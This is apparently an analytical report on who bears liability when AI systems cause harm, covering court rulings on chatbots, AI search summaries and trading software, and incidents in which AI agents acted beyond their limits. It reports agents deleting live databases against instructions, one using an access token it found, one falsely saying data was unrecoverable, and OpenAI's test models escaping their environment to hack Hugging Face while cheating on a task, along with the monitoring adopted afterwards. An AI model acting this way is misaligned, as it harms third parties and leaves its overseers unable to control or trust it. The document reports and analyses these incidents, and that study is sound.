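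They also found that the customers' mistake was of the wrong kind, because it was about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine therefore lost the contract claim, and the court left the amount of damages for later. The trial judge had already refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much in the meantime.

*Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a note by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court, reports that four of the five judges formed the majority. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades, and a price 250 times the market rate is hard to defend by that test.

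The difference could decide the earlier example, in which a hotel's purchasing software orders $400 chairs that the chair company's AI agent has mispriced at $40. If the hotel's programmer wrote a rule to buy whenever a price suddenly fell by 90%, because such prices are usually errors, the chair company has a good chance of escaping the sale even under the majority's test. If the rule was to buy the cheapest suitable chair, the programmer wasn't thinking about pricing errors, and the chair company would probably have to deliver under that test. Under Mance's approach, the hotel would probably lose either way.

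A modern AI agent is not deterministic in the court's sense, and its programmers may never have considered prices. If a court applied the programmer's test anyway, the defense of mistake would nearly always fail, because no programmer would have had the relevant thought. Companies would then be bound by almost every bad bargain their counterparties' agents accepted. A court might reasonably prefer Mance's question for such systems, as the optional exception in the UNCITRAL Model Law would allow.

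### Promises and policies from chatbots

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two tickets between Vancouver and Toronto for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. The airline refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded requests made after travel.

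In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Before the case, Moffatt had sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay the difference in fare.

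Air Canada may never have made the argument the case is famous for. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) write that the airline claimed its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Those words come from the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who was describing what he thought the airline's position was "in effect". Rivers noted that Air Canada never explained why it should not be liable for its representatives. He called the position "remarkable" and answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

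Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 for the overcharge plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. A company that could show careful testing might do better under this rule, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The airline also did not supply the contract terms it relied on, so the decision does not settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it.

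Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice for the full fare, so the chatbot's answer helped sell the tickets. Air Canada kept the full price and refused the discount that had led to the sale. This is closer than most chatbot disputes to the partial ratification that agency law forbids, although Rivers decided the case on other grounds.

A company can also disown a chatbot's statement but still bear the loss. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing code, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. An AI support agent called "Sam" told one of them that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. Several users said publicly that they were cancelling their subscriptions, which cost about $20 a month.

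Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, blamed an incorrect reply from a "front-line AI support bot". He apologized, confirmed that customers could use several machines, refunded the user who had complained and said that the company would label AI replies to support emails. Nobody sued. Cursor was plainly right to disown the statement, since customers were better off without the policy. The case doesn't show what Cursor would have done if Sam had made a mistake in customers' favor, such as promising everyone a free year.

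### Google's own words in Munich

The Cursor and Air Canada disputes involved the companies' own customers. AI systems also make false statements about people who have never used them and have no contract with the companies that operate them.

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the ordinary search results. The overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies and accused it of luring customers into subscriptions and changing its name to avoid being traced. One source cited in the overview was a law firm's warning about a different business.

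The publisher and a related company complained to Google in February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ordered Google on May 28 not to repeat most of the statements. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The publishers had not asked for damages in these interim proceedings, so Google's immediate cost was 80% of the court fees and of the publishers' legal costs. The court rejected the publishers' request on two other statements, one because they hadn't shown it was false and the other because it didn't appear in the overviews.

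Google disowned the overviews by arguing that it only ran a search engine, which automatically displayed information from other people's websites. Under German law, a search engine operator is generally liable for other people's content only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court instead treated the overviews as Google's own statements. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the false statements ordinary but this theory of liability unusual.

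The court reasoned in part that the AI had written the answer in its own words and given it a structure found in none of the sources, including advice on what customers should do. More importantly, some of the accusations appeared on none of the linked pages. Because no other website had made those accusations, the publishers would have had no effective remedy if Google were not responsible for them. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists these as the three main grounds for the decision. The court added that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

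Google also argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. They added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. This is a good answer to many AI disclaimers, because a company that promotes its answers as a way to save time can't easily expect customers to spend that time checking them.

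The ruling was less strict than some headlines suggested. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint. It didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained twice and Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources. By the hearing, Google was showing a different text but could not rule out that the old accusations would return. The court would have accepted a promise backed by a penalty, but Google had not given one.

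Google told The Decoder that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That doesn't explain accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Tech Times reported on June 12 that the company would appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). No higher court appears to have ruled by early December.

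### Why warnings helped OpenAI

A year earlier, in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia state court rejected a claim over a similar falsehood. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found that the answer was wrong and never published it.

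Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and ChatGPT had told Riehl in the same conversation that it couldn't open the link he gave it. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless or had acted with the "actual malice" that American law requires when a public figure sues. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

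Google and OpenAI used their users' caution to support different arguments. Google said the overview was not its own statement, since readers could check the sources. In the Georgia case, the warnings affected how a reader would understand ChatGPT's words, so OpenAI could win without persuading the court that somebody else was responsible for them.

The audiences also differed. Riehl was a single reader who had used the tool for some time, had seen its warnings and had the real lawsuit to check the answer against. Anyone who searched for the publisher might see the overview, which the Munich judges found complete in itself and without any sign that it might be unreliable. A prominent warning might have helped Google a little, but the judges' point about usefulness suggests it would not have been enough.

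The results may have depended more on the remedies sought than on the warnings. Walters sought damages, so he had to prove fault, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct the answer. The publishers wanted Google to stop, and a German court can order that without finding that anyone was careless. If Riehl had believed ChatGPT and published the accusation, and Walters had lost sponsors as a result, OpenAI's case would have been weaker, but it could still have won because Walters would still have had to prove fault.

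The Georgia court gave OpenAI credit both for warning users and for working to reduce errors. Crediting the work on errors is sensible because it gives developers a reason to improve their models. A warning is easy to add and prevents harm only if people act on it, so a rule that gave much weight to warnings alone would let companies bear less of the loss without making their systems safer.

### Should the law treat an AI agent as its deployer's agent?

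Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, want to extend the Munich court's approach well beyond search. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), a newspaper version of their essay, they call the ruling "the accountability we need". They compare an AI Overview to a newspaper article because it rewrites what other people have said instead of passing it on.

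Their general rule, in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), is that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". Under this rule, a company should be liable for an AI's errors if it would be liable for the same errors by a human writer, and an AI agent's signature should bind it to a contract if a human agent's would. Otherwise, they argue, employers would have little reason to hire writers, lawyers or doctors, because AI is cheaper and would also remove the liability for mistakes.

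The incentive argument is strong, and it applies even when the AI makes no more mistakes than a person would. Suppose a human adviser costs $100 a case and makes errors that cost clients $20 on average, which the firm has to pay. An AI adviser costs $90 a case, but its errors cost clients $50 on average. The AI costs more in total, at $140 a case compared with $120, but a firm that can disown the AI's errors pays only $90, so it replaces the human.

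The word "agent" is less helpful, because it would let a deployer argue that its AI lacked authority. The tribunal in *Moffatt* and the court in Munich avoided this problem by treating the output as the company's own. Schneier and Sanders's examples also involve different standards of liability. A contract can bind a company that did nothing wrong, but a doctor who gives bad advice is liable for malpractice only if the advice was careless. Under their rule, a deployer would therefore be as liable as if a person had done the work, so it would not always be liable for what its AI did.

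The best objection to full liability is that it could remove services that do more good than harm. Suppose a free AI summary earns its provider a tenth of a cent and is worth two cents to the reader, but one summary in a million causes someone else a €5,000 loss. The average loss is half a cent per summary, so the summaries are worth having. But a provider that paid for every loss would lose money on average and shut the service down, and its competitors would avoid the country.

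Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that liability could make many current uses of AI agents unprofitable. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) adds that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany and still offer its search engine, while a chatbot company has nothing to offer without its answers. Some chatbot companies might therefore leave any country that follows the Munich court.

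The objection is strongest for free, general-purpose services, whose providers can't collect most of the value they create. It is much weaker for an airline's chatbot or an AI lawyer, because the company can include the cost of errors in its price. If customers won't pay that price, the service may not be worth its risks. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

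A negligence rule, which California's AB 316 leaves in place, would answer part of the objection, because a provider would not have to pay for errors that occur despite reasonable care. The Munich publishers would still need a way to have false accusations removed, but removal costs much less than compensating everyone for every error.

### How much weight the rulings carry

No organization in these cases won by arguing that its computer had acted alone. The judges usually asked who could have prevented the error and found someone on the organization's side. State Farm's agent could have mentioned the accident, Quoine could have updated its program, Air Canada could have made its chatbot match its policy, and Google could have compared the overview with its sources. OpenAI won because the court was satisfied with its precautions and found no harm.

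The agreement among these rulings carries limited legal weight. They come from four countries and rest variously on waiver, contract, negligence and a company's right to its reputation, and most have little binding force on other courts. *Moffatt* comes from a tribunal that Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* equates with Ontario's Small Claims Court, so other courts need not follow it. *Walters* is a trial court's decision. The Munich ruling is an interim order from a court of first instance, and the law firm Grünecker's note *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) places it in an "emerging debate" alongside a Berlin decision from the same period.

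The older cases come from higher courts but also have limits. The Tenth Circuit applied Kansas law, on which the Kansas courts have the final word. *Quoine* binds Singapore's lower courts, but its test of knowledge covers only deterministic programs, so it excludes most of the AI systems companies now deploy.

These disputes are also an unusual sample. A company that expects to lose often pays quietly, as the warranty company and the BMW dealership did, and a customer with a small loss often gives up. Arbitration clauses keep other disputes out of public view. The cases that produce rulings tend to involve a determined claimant and a company that misjudged its position, so they probably make disowning an AI system look harder than it usually is.

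Moffatt spent about fifteen months pursuing C$650.88 without a lawyer. During that time, Air Canada offered a C$200 goodwill coupon. If Moffatt had accepted it and dropped the matter, the airline would have borne less than a third of the loss, and the tribunal would not have written a decision.

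## Disputes over what AI agents did and decided

Jake Moffatt lost a sum of money that Air Canada could easily refund. An AI agent with access to a company's systems can delete its records or break into another company's systems. Such harm is harder to put right, and several businesses may have contributed to it. These disputes are easier to compare if we ask who had been gaining from the system, what it did, whom the organization blamed, who paid, and what changed afterwards.

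### Deleted databases and a cloud outage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which lets customers create software by describing it in ordinary language. He liked the agent enough to run up about $600 in extra charges within days, so both he and Replit were benefiting. Then the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing. It also wrongly told him that the data couldn't be recovered.

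Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised a refund, and Replit began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Replit could instead have answered that Lemkin had let an experimental tool work on live data. Accepting the blame was probably also good business, because the refund cost Replit little and Lemkin had a large online following.

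Replit had built the agent and hosted the database, so it had few others to blame. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, depended on three other companies when it lost its data in April 2026. Its agent came from Cursor, whose support bot had invented a policy a year earlier, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted the data. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the live database and its backups. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, adds that the agent had run into a problem with its credentials and used an access token it found in an unrelated file.

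PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted as lifeof_jer. His complaint has some merit, because Railway's system deleted a database and its backups in response to a single request. But each of the four companies involved could truthfully blame the other three. PocketOS's own files contained a token with enough permissions to make the deletion request, Cursor had designed the tool that let the agent act without approval, and Anthropic had trained the model that used the token.

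PocketOS and its car rental customers bore the disruption. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway helped recover the data and added safeguards. The database records no payment by Cursor or Anthropic. Anthropic may not have had a contract with PocketOS, which used the model through Cursor.

Crane also publicized a "written confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will usually produce a plausible apology when asked for one, and an apology doesn't show why the token had such broad powers. It does make the agent look like the culprit, as does the phrase "goes rogue" in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026).

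In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It added that the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to review their spending, in one region of China.

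Amazon sells Kiro, so a story about a faulty agent could hurt it more than one about a careless engineer. That puts the engineer at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the product. But Amazon would be responsible for the loss either way, because an employer is responsible for its engineers' mistakes as well as its software's. Amazon also admitted that its access controls were badly configured, and it began requiring a second person to review access to live systems. Showing asymmetry would require knowing how Amazon explains good results. If the same engineer had used Kiro to finish a month's work in a day, Amazon might well have given Kiro the credit.

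### Whether OpenAI blamed "rogue" agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when some of the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own models were responsible and said so publicly a day later.

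Many headlines attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) is one example, but it quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying only that OpenAI had "a significant security incident". Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) doesn't quote the company using the word either. Neither of OpenAI's two main public accounts, from July 21 and August 26, uses the word. The company preferred "misaligned", as in the title of its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

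The word "rogue" came from the press, and experts disagreed about whether it fit. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who thought the agent had simply cheated at its assigned task. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, accepted "rogue" if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malice.

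OpenAI acknowledged much of its role from the start. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that "a combination of OpenAI models" had driven the incident and that it had deliberately weakened their safeguards for the test. OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that "this incident should never have occurred". It concedes that the company had not applied to these tests the protections it gives customers, and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying technical report was slightly more guarded, saying in the passage Fortune quotes that those signals "could have" done so.

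The August account also describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", and critics object to this description. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that describing an agent as acting on its own deflects some criticism from the company, even though people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, extend the objection to the word "misaligned". They point out that after an alert on June 27, OpenAI staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, and that the company resumed testing on July 7 after a second alert.

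They are right that an investigation should cover those decisions. But OpenAI used "misaligned" in the same document where it admitted missing early warnings, so the word didn't entirely hide the company's role. Engineers also need to know why the models behaved as they did, because better supervision alone would leave the next version with the same tendencies.

OpenAI's account is more doubtful on who knew what. In late May, one internal team had seen agents getting disallowed internet access. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 alert did not appreciate the significance of what the agents had been doing. A court that attributed employees' combined knowledge to the company, as the Tenth Circuit did with State Farm, would give this explanation little weight. But the State Farm case concerned an insurance policy and doesn't bind a court hearing claims over a hack.

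Hugging Face bore the first costs, including those of the investigation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reports that Delangue wanted $100 million in computing power from OpenAI and complete records of what the models had done. OpenAI had not agreed by July 27, but it did give Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity program and help with the investigation.

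The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argues that what OpenAI owes depends on whether a machine escaped by itself or an engineer set up the test badly. That distinction may affect how the public sees Hugging Face's request, but it is a poor way to decide who should pay, because in either case OpenAI chose to run the test and Hugging Face had no say.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training, put its largest planned training run on hold and required automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during tests like this one. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI thus accepted that its models caused the harm and that its precautions were inadequate, but it has not accepted that it broke the law.

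### The FTC's view, and the gap in hacking law

American officials mostly refused to hold the agents responsible. *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Scott Bessent as putting responsibility on OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents".

On September 25, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, made the same point more generally. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson criticized humanlike language about AI agents as a way to shield companies from liability. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, Ferguson said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He did not want new laws yet and thought the FTC should enforce the ones it has. News reports the following week confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and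 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

Ferguson's comparison works best when the tool follows instructions, but OpenAI says its models did something nobody had told them to do. Even so, the owner of a truck that rolls down a hill can't escape liability by showing that nobody was driving, because somebody should have set the brake. Ferguson's remarks suggest how the FTC would answer a company that blamed its agent, though they aren't a legal ruling. The agency generally doesn't need to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so it would be little help to the company that its agent has no mind.

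Hacking law is different because it usually depends on what a person intended. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified to a Senate subcommittee the week after Ferguson spoke. Ohm agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators but said, in Zweifel-Keegan's summary, that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer.

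Suppose a manager at the chair company asks an AI agent to find out what a competitor charges its largest customers. The agent finds a leaked password and uses it to open the competitor's private price list. The manager intended to learn the prices but did not intend a break-in, and the law does not recognize the agent as having intentions. If a human employee had done this to help the company, prosecutors could often have attributed the employee's intent to the company.

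Treating software as a tool makes it harder for a company to escape a contract, but it can help a company accused of hacking, because only the software chose to use the password and a tool doesn't make choices. A company would be easier to prosecute if it knew its agent was breaking into other systems and left it running, so it matters more who at OpenAI knew what.

The first lawsuit over the incident faces this problem. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's anti-hacking law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the nonprofit is seeking an order against further unauthorized access, but no damages. Its complaint cites AB 316, which bars defendants in the state from blaming an AI's autonomy. But AB 316 only removes a defense, and most offenses under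 the anti-hacking law require someone to have knowingly accessed a computer. The nonprofit must also show that it is entitled to sue, since Hugging Face is not a party. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

When California sued on November 16, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided much of the difficulty by relying on other laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It dismisses "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI's August admissions may help the state on this point, especially the finding that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before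 the break-in.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky. This demand addresses asymmetric ratification unusually directly, because it targets the company's gains as well as the harm it caused. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Both suits are still at an early stage.

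### Why credit for a proof is different

On September 8, between the break-in and the lawsuits, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 of its agents had found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model.

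The agents' independence helped OpenAI in both cases by making the proof more impressive and the break-in look less like something the company had done. But OpenAI described the models as its own both times, so it did not disown the agents that caused harm.

Accepting credit for a proof also isn't ratification in the legal sense. OpenAI had set its agents to work on mathematics, so there was no unauthorized act to approve. Publishing the result didn't commit OpenAI to a deal with anyone, and the proof is equally valid whoever found it. A principal has to ratify a whole transaction or none of it, but mathematicians can divide the credit, perhaps giving Buckmaster some for the method and OpenAI some for the proof.

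The break-in produced little that OpenAI could keep. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the company says their effort did not improve their scores. A closer example of asymmetric ratification would be a proof that relied on notes the agents had stolen from another mathematician's computer. If OpenAI published that proof while insisting that the theft was unauthorized, it would be accepting what the agents produced and disowning how they got it.

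### When a company denies that its tool decided anything

Companies that use software to make decisions about people often say that the software didn't make the decisions. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has taken this position in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the insurer used the estimates to cut off payment for nursing home care against doctors' advice. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken a leg and an ankle. When the insurer stopped paying, Lokken's family spent about $150,000 on another year of care.

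UnitedHealth says that nH Predict only guides caregivers and does not make coverage decisions. Admitting that the program makes them could amount to admitting a breach of contract, because the company wrote in its insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors would decide. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims based on those documents proceed. In early 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and no court had ruled on who or what made the decisions.

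A human signature on each refusal doesn't settle whether a person or the program decided. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran nH Predict wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the program's estimate. On a 20-day stay, an employee could depart from the estimate by less than five hours. If the report is accurate, the program came close to making the decisions itself. The insurer's records of how often staff departed from the estimates would be better evidence than either side's description.

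The families also allege that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, based on how often patients win their appeals. That figure is unreliable, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Their allegation that only about 0.2% of patients appeal may matter more. An insurer that wrongly ended payment for 1,000 patients, saving $10,000 on each, would pay back $20,000 if two of them appealed and won. It would keep $9.98 million and have little financial reason to correct its program.

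In *Mobley v. Workday*, the developer denies that its tool makes decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that no person read the application, though the employer could still have written the rule that rejected it.

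Workday answered that it only supplies software and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. Under this theory the legal agent was Workday, a company that can be sued, rather than its software, so agency law made it harder for a company to escape responsibility.

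In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The case was still pending in early 2026, and the court had not found that the software discriminated against anyone.

An employer can also deny responsibility by saying that it relied on a neutral score. This is a weak legal defense in the United States, where employers can be liable for a screening method's discriminatory effects even if they didn't intend them. But rejected applicants seldom know how an employer screened them, and someone rejected by a hundred employers would have to sue each one separately to challenge every rejection.

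### A partial refund and some missing cases

Some organizations accept at least part of the loss. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report on welfare compliance to an Australian government department, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model but didn't publicly blame the model. It corrected the report and repaid the final installment of its fee.

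Deloitte still kept most of its fee, and the department said the report's recommendations had not changed. A partial refund may have been fair if most of the work was sound, but Deloitte disclosed its use of AI only in the corrected version. The department had therefore paid for the original without knowing from the report that it should check for invented sources.

Like the court rulings, these seven cases are too unusual to show how often organizations disown what their AI systems do. Most of what outsiders know about the OpenAI incident comes from the companies involved, as Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues point out. There is no evidence in any of the cases that an organization accepted one unauthorized action because it was beneficial and refused a similar one because it wasn't. The cases also lack a comparison with similar actions by people. Amazon might have explained the outage in the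 same way if the engineer had typed the commands, and UnitedHealth's critics accused insurers of refusing too much care long before nH Predict existed.

| Case | Who had been gaining | What the system did | Whom the organization blamed | Who paid | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Replit and its customer | Deleted a live database | Itself | Customer lost time; Replit promised a refund | Separate test and live databases |
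| PocketOS, 2026 | PocketOS and its suppliers | Deleted a live database and backups | Two vendors | PocketOS and its customers; Railway helped recover the data | Railway added safeguards |
| Amazon, 2025–26 | Amazon, as user and seller of Kiro | Deleted a working environment, according to the Financial Times | An engineer's permissions | Amazon; some customers lost a service | Second person reviews access to live systems |
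| OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI, from the test results | Broke into Hugging Face | Misaligned models and its own weak safeguards | Hugging Face at first; lawsuits pending | Stricter monitoring; some training paused |
| UnitedHealth, since 2023 | The insurer, if care ended sooner | Estimated how long patients needed care | Denies that the tool decided | Patients' families so far | No ruling on the main question |
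| Workday, since 2023 | Workday and employers | Screened job applicants | Says employers decide | Rejected applicants, if the claims are true | Other applicants over 40 may join |
| Deloitte, 2025 | Deloitte | Helped produce a report with invented sources | Did not publicly blame the model | Deloitte repaid part of its fee | Corrected report disclosed the use of AI |

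## Whether exposure to losses changes how organizations monitor AI

Replit, Amazon and OpenAI all tightened their controls after their systems caused trouble, but bad publicity could explain this just as well as the prospect of paying for the harm. A test would need to compare similar organizations that expect to pay different shares of the harm their AI systems do, or track the same organizations before and after a change in who pays. There is very little direct evidence of either kind.

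One anecdote from Desai and Riedl fits the theory. A chief executive's AI software quoted customers the wrong prices, and he honored the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. Paying for the errors gave him a reason to test, but someone who honors wrong prices may be careful enough to test the software anyway.

### How closely companies watch their agents

A 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives a rough picture of how much companies monitor AI agents. 53% of respondents let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but had people review riskier ones. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% ran their agents fully autonomously. According to The Paypers, 418 IT and security professionals answered the survey online in January.

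Controls were looser for agents that went beyond their limits. For these agents, 38% of respondents required human approval, 24% required a log entry, and only 11% blocked the action automatically. A company that only logs an oversized order, rather than blocking it, can still decide later whether to accept it. The low figure for blocking could mean that companies wanted to keep that choice, but it seems likelier that they found automatic blocks kept interrupting useful work.

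Many companies also lack the records they would need to resolve a dispute. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (March 2026) reports that 68% of organizations can't clearly tell an agent's activity from an employee's. If the chair company were among them, it might be unable to show that its software, not its human buyer, had placed the foam order. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes a survey of 228 professionals in which most organizations had agents in core systems but split responsibility for what those agents could access.

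Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 750 technology executives and reported that nobody was actively monitoring or securing 47% of their companies' agents. Some accounts of the survey instead give 47% as the monitored share, so the unmonitored share can be stated only as about half.

Estimates of how often agents are involved in security incidents vary even more. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 47% of respondents reported such an incident in the past year. The figure was nearly two-thirds in the January survey. Gravitee reported 88%, partly because it counted suspected incidents. Gravitee and Token Security, which commissioned the January survey, both have a commercial interest in alarming results.

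None of these figures separates companies that expect to pay for their agents' harm from companies that don't. A company that disowned every outside loss might still monitor its agents somewhat, because incidents can also harm the company itself, and a contract with a supplier can't remove the cost of lost work. Among organizations that reported incidents in January, 61% had data exposed and 43% had their operations disrupted.

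### What malpractice law did to medical care

Economists have measured the effect of liability on care much better in medicine. In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used an unusual rule in the US military's health system. Active-duty service members couldn't sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their spouses and children could, as could anyone treated at a civilian hospital.

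Soldiers and their families differ in age and health, so comparing only those two groups could mislead. Frakes and Gruber therefore also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which pushed patients into civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. They found what they call suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

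The doctors apparently did more when patients could sue, as the economic model predicts, but the extra care didn't make patients noticeably safer. This is the over-caution that critics of liability warn about. By contrast, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, found that hospital patient safety gradually worsened in five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2006, compared with states that had no new cap. But when Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020, most showed no link between greater liability risk and better care.

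The military study is the most useful of these for AI because it compares liability with none at all, while a cap only reduces what a hospital might owe. It still may not carry over, for three reasons:

- The government, and not the doctor, paid successful claims against military hospitals. The doctors were responding to the prospect of a lawsuit, and a company might respond differently to the prospect of a bill.
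- Doctors have to keep medical records whether or not the patient can sue. A company can often choose whether to log what its AI system does, so liability could lead it to keep fewer records.
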